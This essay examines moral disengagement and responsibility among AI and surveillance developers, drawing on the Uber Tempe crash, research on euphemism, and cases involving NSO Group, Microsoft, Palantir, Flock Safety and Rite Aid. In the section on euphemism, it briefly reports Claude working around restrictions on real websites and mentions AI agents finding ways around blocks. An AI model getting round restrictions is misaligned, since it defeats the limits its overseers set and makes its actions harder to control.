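Griffin, Green and Welie are more skeptical of such accounts. In *Excuses, excuses* (2025), they use Thompson's work on many hands to examine what developers said in earlier studies. They agree that employers treat developers as central to the business but marginal as moral agents, and call this morally unjustifiable. But they think developers must still answer for their choices. Devdiscourse's news summary, *'Problem of many hands' shields AI developers from blame*, lists the four excuses they examine.

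One argument for limiting developers' responsibility is that they answer only for the uses they intended. Griffin and colleagues reply that anyone who foresees misuse must at least try to design against it. A second argument is that developers don't know how others will use the system. Griffin and colleagues reply that the people who select and organize the data are best placed to anticipate misuse. That seems too strong for the student who had never seen the X-ray machine, or for the author of a general-purpose tool with thousands of users.

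Developers who plead compulsion, saying their boss ordered the work, are sometimes right. But they often choose the parameters and thresholds themselves, and at Ardley a small change in the matching threshold could prevent many wrongful stops. The fourth excuse, that the harm is inevitable, depends on what would happen if the developer refused.

In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Griffin says that legal responsibility should rest with the deploying companies or their chief executives, but that developers should have to account for their choices. She also mentions the "plausible deniability" of having built only a small piece of a system. People in the die-roll experiments got similar deniability by giving vague instructions through a profit dial, whereas developers get it from the division of work.

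### Powerless or disengaged?

There is good evidence that many of these people lack power, as they say. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees learned from an announcement that executives had canceled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but had no part in it. Ali and colleagues found that even ethics teams in technology companies lacked the authority to act on the problems they identified, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Writers at Brookings, a Washington research institution, say there may be no employee at an AI lab who can stop a release alone.

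If that is right, "it's not my decision" is not necessarily displacement of responsibility. Widder and Nafus also thought the translation engineer was stating what he believed was a fact, not excusing himself. He had begun the interview by apologizing that his project was too simple to be of much use to them.

The argument that engineers disengage morally rests on the smaller choices they do control. One team removed parts of its toolkit that would have made it easy to turn face detection (finding a face) into face recognition (identifying whose it is). Another engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night, and realized that the software would report them for resting. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. Neither team had formal authority over what customers did, but both made harm less likely. The virtual-reality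 lead had a similar opportunity to learn about his customers, but he wanted his company to keep him out of those conversations, much like the officials in Bandura's account who avoid asking questions.

The interviewees also talked about their work differently when they were outside the office. Widder and Nafus noticed that they often described their choices in the passive voice, as if nobody had made them. But when friends asked one man whether his AI work helped drones kill people, he couldn't say it was untrue. Bandura's theory would predict this, because friends can activate moral standards that stay inactive at the office.

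Both readings can be true of one person. "I can't stop this release" may be accurate and also comforting, and the comfort may keep the speaker from doing the smaller things they can do. It helps to ask how people used the power they had, such as whether Ardley's engineers put the night error rate on the first page of their report or in an appendix, and whether they asked what an alert would lead to. The interview studies can't settle this, because the researchers had the engineers' accounts but not the records of what they did, and nobody compared the same people with and without authority. I would be generous to the engineers about the final decision to release and less so about thresholds, documentation and questions nobody asked.

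Powerlessness also comes partly from acting alone. An engineer may be right that one objection would change nothing, but the engineers as a group could stop the project. The Brookings writers note that AI builders could organize, as workers at Amazon and Google have at times. A related problem is that everyone has a little influence and nobody has to answer for the decision, and a common proposal is to name one owner for each decision.

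### The moral crumple zone and the Uber crash

When a system fails, people may blame far fewer people than shared the work. For example, an operator who had little control may take the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

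On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events almost to the hundredth of a second.

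The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to wait one second before braking. An alarm sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The operator in the driver's seat, who had been looking down for about five seconds, looked up a second before impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

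| Who | What they decided or did | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's developers | Programmed the one-second delay, ruled out emergency braking that would only soften a crash, and made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk | That false alarms might make the car brake hard for no reason, and that the operator was the main safeguard in an emergency |
| Uber's managers | Removed the second operator from the test cars and rarely checked how operators behaved | Recordings from a camera pointed at the operator |
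| Volvo, which made the car | Enabled Uber to have the car's own collision warning and automatic braking switch off while Uber's software drove | That the two radar systems might interfere with each other, and that the brakes couldn't rank competing commands |
| The operator | Streamed a television show on her phone | The road, whenever she looked up, but no alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact |
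| Arizona's transportation department | Allowed testing without a safety-focused approval process | No application setting out how Uber would manage the risks, since it didn't require one |

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, as contributing causes. It also listed the state's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions".

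These findings concern causes. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. In March 2019, eight months before the board adopted its report, a county prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator, the only person charged, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

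The operator only partly fits the definition of a moral crumple zone, though she is often given as an example. She had a clear duty to watch the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the phone records and the tablet's data contradicted her. She had more control than the term implies, and she was to blame for not using it.

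Her employer had made the duty harder to perform, though. Porter and colleagues say that a person should be able to fulfil a duty with the support they have, and they give instant human takeover of a self-driving car as an example of an unrealistic duty. The operator had ridden the same loop 73 times with the software driving. On her last trip, she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. If this was a habit, Uber had a camera that could have revealed it. The company had never reprimanded her, and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Other people might also deserve blame, even though she was at fault.

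The record is less clear about whether anyone at Uber was morally disengaged. Uber said it added the one-second delay because false alarms could cause extreme maneuvers. This was a real engineering concern, and other drivers had rear-ended its test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half. Relying on a human for emergencies is not necessarily an excuse, but people who honestly rely on a safeguard have a reason to check that it works, and the managers rarely looked at the recordings, even after they had removed the second operator. That is consistent with displacing responsibility onto the person in the seat, but also with overconfidence, since the company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Volvo's simulations after the crash suggested that its own braking system, which switched off when Uber's software took over, would have avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations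 of her movement. Uber later made that system available during automated driving, put a second operator back in the cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

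## Does softer wording make a harmful decision easier to take?

According to the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash, Uber used the term "action suppression" for the one second in which its test cars held off emergency braking. An engineer could defend the term, since the software did suppress an action. But it gives a manager less information than a statement that the car will keep driving toward whatever is in front of it for another second, and that may make the delay easier to approve.

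In Bandura's theory, euphemistic labeling makes it easier for people to do harm, as well as to describe it afterwards. Most researchers have studied only how wording affects people who hear about the act later, which is easier to test.

### Four forms of euphemism

Bandura describes four forms of softer wording, and AI companies have used phrases that fit each of them. The simplest form replaces a disturbing word with a mild one. For example, in October 2026 Anthropic reported "unintended model actions", which were mostly cases where Claude had worked around a restriction while using real websites.

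Convoluted jargon makes the harm hard to picture, as "action suppression" does.

The passive voice lets a writer describe an action without saying who did it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. The company explained that "an unauthorized modification was made" to the chatbot's instructions, wording that leaves out who made it.

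The last form borrows the vocabulary of a respectable field. Bandura's example is the Watergate conspirators, who described their crimes in the language of team sports. AI researchers took "hallucination" from psychiatry as a term for false statements that sound true, and it appears in the title of OpenAI's 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

AI companies can also leave themselves out of a sentence without using the passive, by making the product its subject. Petersen and Almor (2025) give several examples in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, including OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". This wording comes close to displacing responsibility onto the algorithm, though people also talk this way about cars and printers without trying to excuse anyone.

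### How onlookers judge

In *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021), 1,906 people in the United States judged actions more favorably when the description used an agreeable term, such as "enhanced interrogation", instead of a disagreeable one, such as "torture". Ohio University (2019) describes five other experiments on the same two terms, in which both liberals and conservatives reacted more negatively to "torture", even when the practices described were identical. Softer labels also made people think bribery and fraud were less serious and want less punishment for them, according to experiments with 3,081 participants in *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024).

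Speakers also risk little by using soft wording. In Walker's dissertation, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (2023), participants considered both the agreeable and the disagreeable descriptions largely truthful, and thought the people who used them were much more trustworthy than liars.

The size of the effect varies a lot. Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2021), in *Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool*, asked 340 French participants to rate six questionable business practices from 1 (very unethical) to 7 (very ethical). Half read plain descriptions and half read euphemisms. All participants also said whether they would sign a petition against each practice. Four of the six practices show the range.

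| Plain version | Softer version | Average rating, plain and soft | Would sign a petition, plain and soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used moral harassment to make staff resign without compensation | Increased "professional constraints", leading to "voluntary termination" | 1.11 and 3.00 | 81% and 28% |
| Spread sewage sludge on farmland | Spread "biosolids" on farmland | 2.35 and 3.18 | 48% and 35% |
| Paid officials a bribe | Paid officials a "soft commission" | 1.56 and 2.00 | 53% and 50% |
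| Polluted a river | "Discharged effluents" in a river | 1.18 and 1.08 | 84% and 84% |

The harassment case showed a large effect, but its two versions differ in more than tone. The plain one gives the company's motive, to get rid of people without paying them, and the softer one omits it. Participants who read about "professional constraints" may not have realized that there was any harassment. The bribery versions differ by little more than a word, and the rating changed by less than half a point while the petition figures hardly changed. The effect of "biosolids" falls in between, perhaps because many people don't know what biosolids are. Much of a euphemism's effect therefore probably comes from the facts it leaves out. Walker's results support this, because telling participants more about an act reduced the effect of the wording, though it didn't remove it.

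Grammar has similar effects. Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Officer-Involved*, showed 2,402 people a news story about a police killing. The key sentence took one of four forms: "a police officer killed a man", "a man was killed by a police officer", "a man was killed" or "a man dies". The further the sentence was from the first version, the less responsible participants generally held the officer and the lighter the penalties they wanted. The effects were smaller when the story said the victim had a weapon.

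Moreno-Medina and colleagues found that American television stations used softer wording in 35.6 percent of their stories about police killings, compared with 28.8 percent of stories about other killings with an identified suspect. The stations' wording also tended to follow the police department's statement. A company whose product has hurt someone often writes the first account too, and reporters may adopt its phrasing along with its facts.

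Making an AI the subject of a sentence may matter, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Petersen and Almor gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that recommended a dangerous cold remedy, which put several people in the hospital and killed one. In one version the chatbot "made an error", and in the other its creators had designed a tool that generated the recommendation. On average, students gave the company 72 points of responsibility out of 100 in the first version and 69 in the second. The difference was tiny, and the researchers had predicted the opposite direction. The predicted effect appeared only in a statistical model that accounted for each student's experience with AI.

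### From judging to deciding

Nearly all these participants were judging someone else, and experiments on onlookers don't show whether softer wording weakens the self-sanctions of the person who acts.

Farrow and colleagues summarize an experiment by Rittenburg and colleagues in which people read business scenarios. They were more likely to say they would take an action themselves when it was described euphemistically, but they had nothing at stake in their answers. The effect was smaller when money was involved. Participants in *Officer-Involved* who read the vaguer sentences gave only modestly less to a group that campaigns for police reform. Farrow and colleagues also cite research by Suslava, who found that managers' euphemisms for poor results misled investors during earnings calls. Those investors were making real decisions with more at stake, but they were deciding what to pay for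 a share, not whether to harm someone.

Bandura cites a 1975 experiment by other researchers in which adults were more aggressive toward another person when the assault had a sanitized name. This is a relevant test because it measures how wording affects conduct, but a physical attack in a laboratory is very different from a decision in an approval meeting.

In a more recent test, Markowitz, Kouchaki and colleagues (2020), in *The Deception Spiral*, asked people to imagine that they belonged to a research group and to read its statement of values, written either plainly or in abstract, jargon-heavy language. Participants then did puzzles for pay and reported how many they had solved, not knowing that three of the puzzles had no solution. Among 189 people doing word puzzles, those who had read the jargon claimed to have solved an average of 1.05 of the three impossible ones, compared with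 0.75 for those who had read the plain statement. Among 200 students doing number puzzles, the averages were 1.81 and 1.44. Both effects are small (about 0.3 standard deviations) and only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

These findings are also hard to interpret as an effect of euphemism. The jargon described the group's values, not the cheating, and in another experiment it made readers trust a company less. It may have suggested to participants that the group didn't take honesty seriously, which would have influenced them more by setting a bad example than by making cheating sound acceptable. Data Colada, a blog that checks the data behind behavioral research, has also reported evidence of fraud in four studies from other papers by one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, who has denied falsifying data. That isn't evidence against this paper, but other researchers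 should repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

Soft wording may also affect the person who uses it. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015) argue that hinting at a bribe, instead of offering one, can help a driver avoid punishment and keep the sense that what he is doing is permissible. The participants in the die-roll experiments who turned a dial toward profit may have had a similar sense. Soft wording can also affect what a superior learns. Farrow and colleagues point out that an employee who reports wrongdoing in vague terms gives the boss a chance to misunderstand it. Lucas and Fyke, who studied the sexual abuse scandal at Penn State University, concluded that euphemisms had impaired ethical decisions there.

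None of these researchers gave people the authority to release a product and varied only the wording of the memo they read. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Half of a group of product managers could read that a system has "a residual false-positive rate at night" and the other half that it will stop fifteen innocent people a night, with the same test results attached to both memos.

### A substitution test

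Anyone who has to approve a release can do a rough version of this alone. They can take a sentence from the case for approval, rewrite it to name who acts, what they do and who is affected, and reread the case. If the case is just as convincing, the original wording made no difference. If it is less convincing, they have found something to discuss before signing.

OpenAI's sentence about ChatGPT's "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" does fairly well on this test. A rewrite might read, "OpenAI is giving the public a program that will sometimes tell people things that are wrong but sound right, and some of them will act on what they read." The description of the fault hardly changes, because OpenAI had put it plainly, but the rewrite adds the company's action and the people it affects. Mentioning those people makes little difference to the case for release if they want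 help with a poem, but if they are asking how much medicine to give a child, an approver would want to know how many such questions to expect and how the program handles them. The test can't show whether anyone at OpenAI had overlooked this, and the sentence was a public warning, not an approval memo.

Ardley's approval form might read, "A small proportion of night-time alerts will result in courtesy verifications." In plain words, this becomes "Our software will tell guards to stop about fifteen people a night who are not on the list." The engineers who wrote the form would then need to say what happens to those people, so they would have to call the housing authority, where they would learn about the three-alert rule. This plain-wording test is probably most useful when the writer can't complete the sentence. For example, an approver can do little with "an unauthorized modification was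 made" until somebody finds out who made it.

Replacing a euphemism with plainer words can introduce a slant of its own. The disagreeable terms in Walker's experiments were chosen just as deliberately as the agreeable ones, and "Our cameras will hound fifteen innocent tenants a night" is slanted too. A fair rewrite is one that the head of sales would admit is true, even if he wouldn't have chosen it. Benefits should be rewritten the same way, with "safer communities" replaced by a figure for break-ins in particular buildings.

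The order of the plain and euphemistic versions matters as well. In their review of research on framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) stress that its effects are not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. But when participants in the bribery and fraud experiments translated the euphemisms back into plain terms, this only reduced the effect. It is safer to write the plain version first, or to give it to somebody who hasn't seen the euphemistic one. A reader can do this with one memo, but coding thousands of texts for euphemism is harder.

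### When the technical term is the accurate one

Engineers could object that technical terms exist because ordinary words are too vague. "False positive" is more exact than "mistake" because it specifies which of two kinds of mistake the software made. Treating all jargon as evasion would penalize people for being precise, and a test report written entirely in terms of harm would be hard to use.

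"Hallucination" partly deserves this defense because it separates invented facts from other errors, such as out-of-date information or bad arithmetic, which engineers repair differently. But OpenAI described the same fault accurately in everyday words in its warning about ChatGPT. The term can also mislead, because a person who hallucinates usually perceives the world correctly and is having an episode, whereas a chatbot produces its true and false sentences in the same way. And "a hallucination rate of 2 percent" doesn't make clear to a hospital manager that two patient summaries in every hundred may list a drug the patient has never taken. The approval memo should state that risk directly and leave the term to the engineers' report.

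The word "hallucination" has probably lost some of its softness, since many users now hear it as a complaint about AI. Other euphemisms can lose theirs too. Farrow and colleagues cite research by Gernsbacher and colleagues, who found that people viewed disabled individuals more negatively when the description said "special needs" than when it named a disability.

"Unintended action" is harder to defend because it would cover both an AI agent that emails the wrong customer after a typing error and one that finds a way around a block, and an executive ought to respond to these very differently. The phrase works as the title of a report that describes each case, but in a one-line risk summary it would leave out nearly everything the reader needs. "Unintended" is accurate and relevant, because people rightly blame a company less for what it didn't plan, but it becomes less of an excuse over time.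 A company that has seen an agent get around restrictions and keeps using it unchanged can foresee the next case, even if it doesn't intend it.

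## What do the records of surveillance companies show?

Ardley's head of sales says the housing authority decides who gets a letter and Ardley just sends an alert. Real surveillance companies often say something similar about their customers. Court files, company statements and leaked messages now let outsiders compare what four sellers said with what they did. A fifth case concerns a buyer, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The evidence ranges from sworn testimony to the accounts of anonymous employees, so it supports some conclusions much better than others.

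### NSO Group and who runs Pegasus

NSO Group is an Israeli company that licenses spyware called Pegasus to governments. Pegasus can track where a phone's owner goes and turn on the microphone and camera without the owner noticing. In October 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO, alleging that it had sent malware through WhatsApp's system to about 1,400 phones.

NSO has long answered such complaints by saying it doesn't run the software. In September 2024 it told a Thai court, where an activist was suing it, that it "does not operate or utilize its products" and that its government clients do. It said its contracts limit those clients to lawful purposes, such as fighting terrorism and serious crime.

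People who worked for NSO gave a different account under oath. According to The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*, a former employee of NSO's American affiliate said that a customer only had to enter a phone number and press "Install". Yaron Shohat, now the chief executive, testified that customers did not have to run the WhatsApp installation, because NSO and its system handled it. Another executive testified that NSO had secured the WhatsApp accounts and controlled the servers that implanted the spyware and delivered the stolen data. WhatsApp's lawyers chose these passages for their filings. NSO's spokesman replied that only clients operate the system and that NSO employees can't see what it collects.

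Both sides can defend their use of the word "operate". NSO's customers chose which phones to target, and NSO built and ran most of what got into them. The phrase "Our clients operate it" leaves out NSO's role.

In *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024), Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found NSO liable for hacking and breach of contract without settling who carried out each step. NSO had argued that its clients, not NSO, obtained the information from the phones. Hamilton replied that the federal hacking law also covers people who conspire in the offense. She found that NSO had acted intentionally because it redesigned Pegasus to avoid detection after WhatsApp first fixed the weakness. She also penalized NSO for withholding evidence. It had made some of the Pegasus code available, but only to Israeli citizens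 in Israel, which was of little use for a lawsuit in California.

WhatsApp's lawyers counted three methods that NSO had used to break in. They said NSO came back each time one stopped working, even after the lawsuit began. In September 2024 WhatsApp's side asked Tamir Gazneli, NSO's head of research and development, whether the company was still working to get around WhatsApp's security, and he answered, "This is our business."

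A jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages against NSO in 2025. Judge Hamilton cut that to about $4 million in her *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025). She wrote that courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era for her to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious". She also barred NSO, but not its government customers, from using WhatsApp. NSO has appealed against the rulings on liability, damages and the ban, according to *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, a web page by the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization that filed a brief in the case.

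NSO's public statements are consistent with shifting responsibility onto its customers. The testimony is weaker evidence that executives believed the customers were responsible. People who need to think that someone else is doing the hacking would probably not describe their own part in it so readily, although testifying under oath encourages frankness. Someone who says "This is our business" could see the work as legitimate and feel no need to excuse it.

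Moral justification may fit the executives better, since NSO says that Pegasus catches criminals and terrorists. Hamilton declined to weigh that claim. Much of NSO's evidence was under seal, so the company relied on newspaper articles about successful investigations, while WhatsApp offered articles about governments spying on journalists and dissidents. She disregarded both sets of articles. NSO's expert witness admitted that he had never seen Pegasus in use. In 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist after finding that it had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and officials. That finding shows that some customers used the spyware for purposes other than fighting terrorism and serious crime, but not how often they did so.

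The simplest rival explanation is legal strategy. A company that doesn't operate its product is harder to sue, and NSO charged up to $6.8 million a year for access to its WhatsApp method. An executive who felt no guilt would make the same denial if lawyers advised it.

Evidence from Poland has since made the denial harder to maintain. Polish prosecutors are investigating the previous government's use of Pegasus, and in October 2026 they reported a technical analysis by the Internal Security Agency. It found that the part of the system that infected phones had stayed under the manufacturer's "exclusive control" (Smalley, 2026, *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government*). The anti-corruption bureau that ran the operation didn't have the passwords to many administrator accounts.

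The sworn testimony and the Polish analysis together make a good case that NSO ran the spyware's delivery system, but the case that its staff read the collected messages is weaker. Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged in December that NSO "had full access" to the data, as Starks (2026) reported in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*. Tusk says he was himself a target, and he is accusing his political opponents. NSO has always denied having such access and did not respond to Starks.

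WhatsApp also tried and failed to show that NSO had broken the 2025 ban. A Meta investigator reported 23 new WhatsApp accounts that resembled NSO's earlier test accounts. But WhatsApp withheld the details to protect its detection methods, and Hamilton refused in October 2026 to hold NSO in contempt (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). The ruling leaves open whether NSO resumed its earlier conduct.

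### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft examined its work for the Israeli military twice in 2025 and reached different conclusions. In May it said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel had used Microsoft's cloud and AI technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft announced a second review nine days later.

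On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) went further than Smith, reporting that the company had determined that its products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, by AFSC, a Quaker organization that campaigns on the issue, treats the withdrawal as a reversal of the position Microsoft had taken a few months before.

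Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* quotes Smith as saying that, for the second review, Microsoft studied its own business records, such as financial statements and emails, and never opened the customer's files. Unit 8200 had reportedly used the cloud in this way for about three years, so some of those records probably existed when Microsoft gave its first answer in May.

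One explanation is that the first review addressed a different question. A reviewer looking for a link between Azure and an injured person in Gaza might pass over a storage bill from the Netherlands, because storing phone calls does not in itself injure anyone. But a reviewer checking whether a customer had broken Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians would want to know what the storage was for.

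If people at Microsoft morally disengaged, they would have done so by disregarding the consequences, which customer privacy would have made easy. The same facts also fit honest ignorance, since a cloud company has good reasons not to look through its customers' files, including that most customers would leave if it did. Records of what the first reviewers saw and how they interpreted it would help decide between these explanations, but Microsoft has not published them.

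Bandura's theory predicts this reversal when consequences become hard to ignore, as when Milgram's participants could hear the victim. The Guardian described the calls in detail, and protesters pressed Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military. But a company that cared only about its reputation would have reacted the same way.

Two facts favor the more generous reading. Smith told employees that "we decide what products and services to offer", accepting the decision as Microsoft's own when he could have pointed to the customer. In November 2025 Microsoft also added a channel for employees to report concerns about how customers use its technology, and said it would strengthen its checks on sensitive contracts before signing them. Microsoft would have had less reason to invite more complaints if it had only wanted the story to end. The channel's value depends on how Microsoft handles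 complaints that the press hasn't reported.

The withdrawal ended Microsoft's own part in the surveillance seven weeks after the Guardian's article, but it had limited practical effect. Unit 8200 probably still had the calls. It appears to have moved them out of the country within days of the article, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to extracts from the Guardian's later reporting published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not comment. Microsoft also continued to sell cybersecurity services to Israel, GeekWire reported.

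### Palantir and immigration enforcement

Palantir sells software that combines and analyzes large data sets. In April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded it tens of millions of dollars for a system called ImmigrationOS, part of which would help find people the government had marked for deportation. 404 Media's *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database* draws part of this account from Palantir's internal messages and wiki. ICE and Palantir renewed the project in late September.

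Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has publicly justified such work by citing serious crime and national security. But documents and contracts also tie the company to civil immigration enforcement, according to Fortune (2026), and the government can deport people without showing that they have committed a crime. Karp's reasons may be sincere and still cover only part of what the software does.

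The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked Palantir how its human rights promises applied to ICE. Palantir (2026) gave the second reason in its reply of 6 March, describing its approach to human rights as resting on "the need to engage". It said that contracts and customers' secrecy limited how specific it could be. EFF welcomed the company's willingness to answer but concluded that the answers fell short.

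Seven months into the project, some Palantir employees were still worried about it, two people familiar with the matter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). After federal agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, during protests against ICE in Minneapolis in January 2026, staff across the company used Slack, the office messaging service, to demand more information. One employee wrote that Palantir's work with ICE had been "internally swept under the rug", according to WIRED's *Palantir Employees Are Starting to Wonder if They're the Bad Guys*.

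Around this time Palantir began deleting messages after seven days in at least one channel, where most of the internal debate took place. It didn't announce the change beforehand. When an employee asked why, a member of the security team said it was a response to leaks. Managers also updated the internal wiki to explain and defend the ICE contract.

The deletions look like an attempt to keep the consequences out of sight, which would fit disregard of consequences, but they may have been meant to stop leaks. Reporters had been quoting the company's Slack for months, and a security team would want to stop that whatever the subject. Managers who wanted nobody to think about ICE would also have had little reason to write a longer explanation of the work. Whatever the motive, deletion removes messages that could later show who raised an objection and what answer they got.

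Moral justification describes Palantir's public reasons better, but it isn't clear that the company's leaders had a standard to disengage from. If they think strict immigration enforcement is right, they are acting on their own standards, and their critics' disagreement is about politics. The best evidence of a standard Palantir might have broken is its own human rights policy, which is probably why EFF focused on it.

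The argument for engagement is testable in principle. If engagement guided Palantir's decisions, the company should be able to name a feature it refused to build or a practice that ICE changed at its request. Palantir says that contracts limit how much detail it can give, which may well be true. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company engages but must keep quiet about it, or only claims to engage.

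The employees' accounts resemble those of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed. One told WIRED that staff weren't afraid to criticize Karp but wondered "what it would do, if anything". Others acted together, and by late January 450 technology workers, some of them from Palantir, had signed a public letter asking chief executives to cancel their contracts with ICE. All of this is secondhand evidence about what employees felt, and little of it concerns the people who signed the contract.

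### Flock Safety and who controls the data

Flock Safety sells cameras that record the license plates of passing cars. Police departments, towns, schools and private organizations buy them, and police in one place can often search cameras in another. The company says that its customers own and control all the data, and that they, not Flock, decide whether and how to share it. In a statement about a critical report on Washington State, it wrote that it "never shares customer data without their knowledge or permission".

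In 2025, 404 Media reported that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had been able to search more than 80,000 Flock cameras around the country. One police department, a Flock customer, said it did not know or understand that it was sharing data with CBP. An audit of twelve agencies in Illinois, where state law limits such sharing, also found that CBP had gained access, according to Particle.news' *Flock Safety Pauses Federal Pilots*.

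On 25 August, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that some public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information" and that Flock had run "limited pilots" with CBP and with Homeland Security Investigations, another federal agency (Langley, 2025). He added that the company did not "presently" have a contractual relationship with any agency of the Department of Homeland Security. According to a list that Flock later published, the CBP pilot had ended the day before his statement. The list also includes trials with other federal agencies going back to 2021, and one with the federal firearms bureau's Louisville office lasted nearly three years.

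The CBP pilot was limited in time, to about three and a half months, and perhaps in the number of users. A plain description would also say what few readers would guess from "limited pilots", that the company let the border agency search more than 80,000 cameras and that at least one of the police departments that paid for them didn't know.

Local police had also been looking up plates on behalf of ICE, using their own access as Flock customers. Flock's statement that the customer decides is fair for those searches, but not for a pilot that Flock itself arranged with a federal agency. A town can control its sharing only if it knows who is asking and has a setting to refuse them. Langley acknowledged that the system had lacked the right permissions for federal users. Flock Safety then announced that it would put those users in a separate category and keep them out of statewide and nationwide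 searches.

The claim about control could be a case of displacement of responsibility, or an ordinary mistake in a fast-growing company whose sales staff, engineers and spokespeople did not know what the others were doing. Langley's account makes a mistake seem more likely. He said he had gone through the audit logs, which record who searched for what, to find out what had happened. This suggests that he hadn't known. But Flock had those logs all along and could have checked them before telling the public who had access.

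Flock's later changes also show how much control it had kept. Dozens of cities and agencies stopped working with the company over immigration enforcement and unauthorized tracking, and reporters found police officers using the cameras for personal searches. In August 2026 Langley told Fortune (2026) that optional guardrails would become mandatory by 1 January 2027, including a tool that locks out users whose searches look abnormal, pending review. If Flock can require this in 2027, it could probably have required something similar earlier. Leaving the choice to customers was therefore also Flock's decision, even if its reason, that local governments should set their own rules, was respectable.

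### Rite Aid and the vendor that promised nothing

Rite Aid bought face recognition software and used it in some of its stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. The software compared customers with a watchlist and sent alerts to employees. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant staff should ask the person to leave and call the police if the person refused, according to *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, the law firm Manatt's summary of the government's complaint.

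In that complaint, brought in December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US trade regulator, alleged that the software had produced thousands of false matches. The software matched some customers to people Rite Aid had put on the list after incidents thousands of miles away, and it flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. The FTC said false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighborhoods. Employees followed people and accused some of them of past crimes in front of friends and family.

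Rite Aid's first face recognition vendor stated in their contract that it made no promise about the system's accuracy or reliability. According to the FTC, Rite Aid used the system without asking whether anyone had tested it. Rite Aid acted as if the vendor had dealt with accuracy, although the vendor had left that to Rite Aid. Ardley's contract left a similar gap in responsibility for the three-alert rule.

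Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition but disputed the allegations. *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (Claims Journal, 2023) quotes the company describing the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores that it had ended more than three years earlier. "Pilot" is an odd word for a system that lasted eight years. A pilot also normally tests whether a system works, and the FTC's main charge was that Rite Aid had not tested this one.

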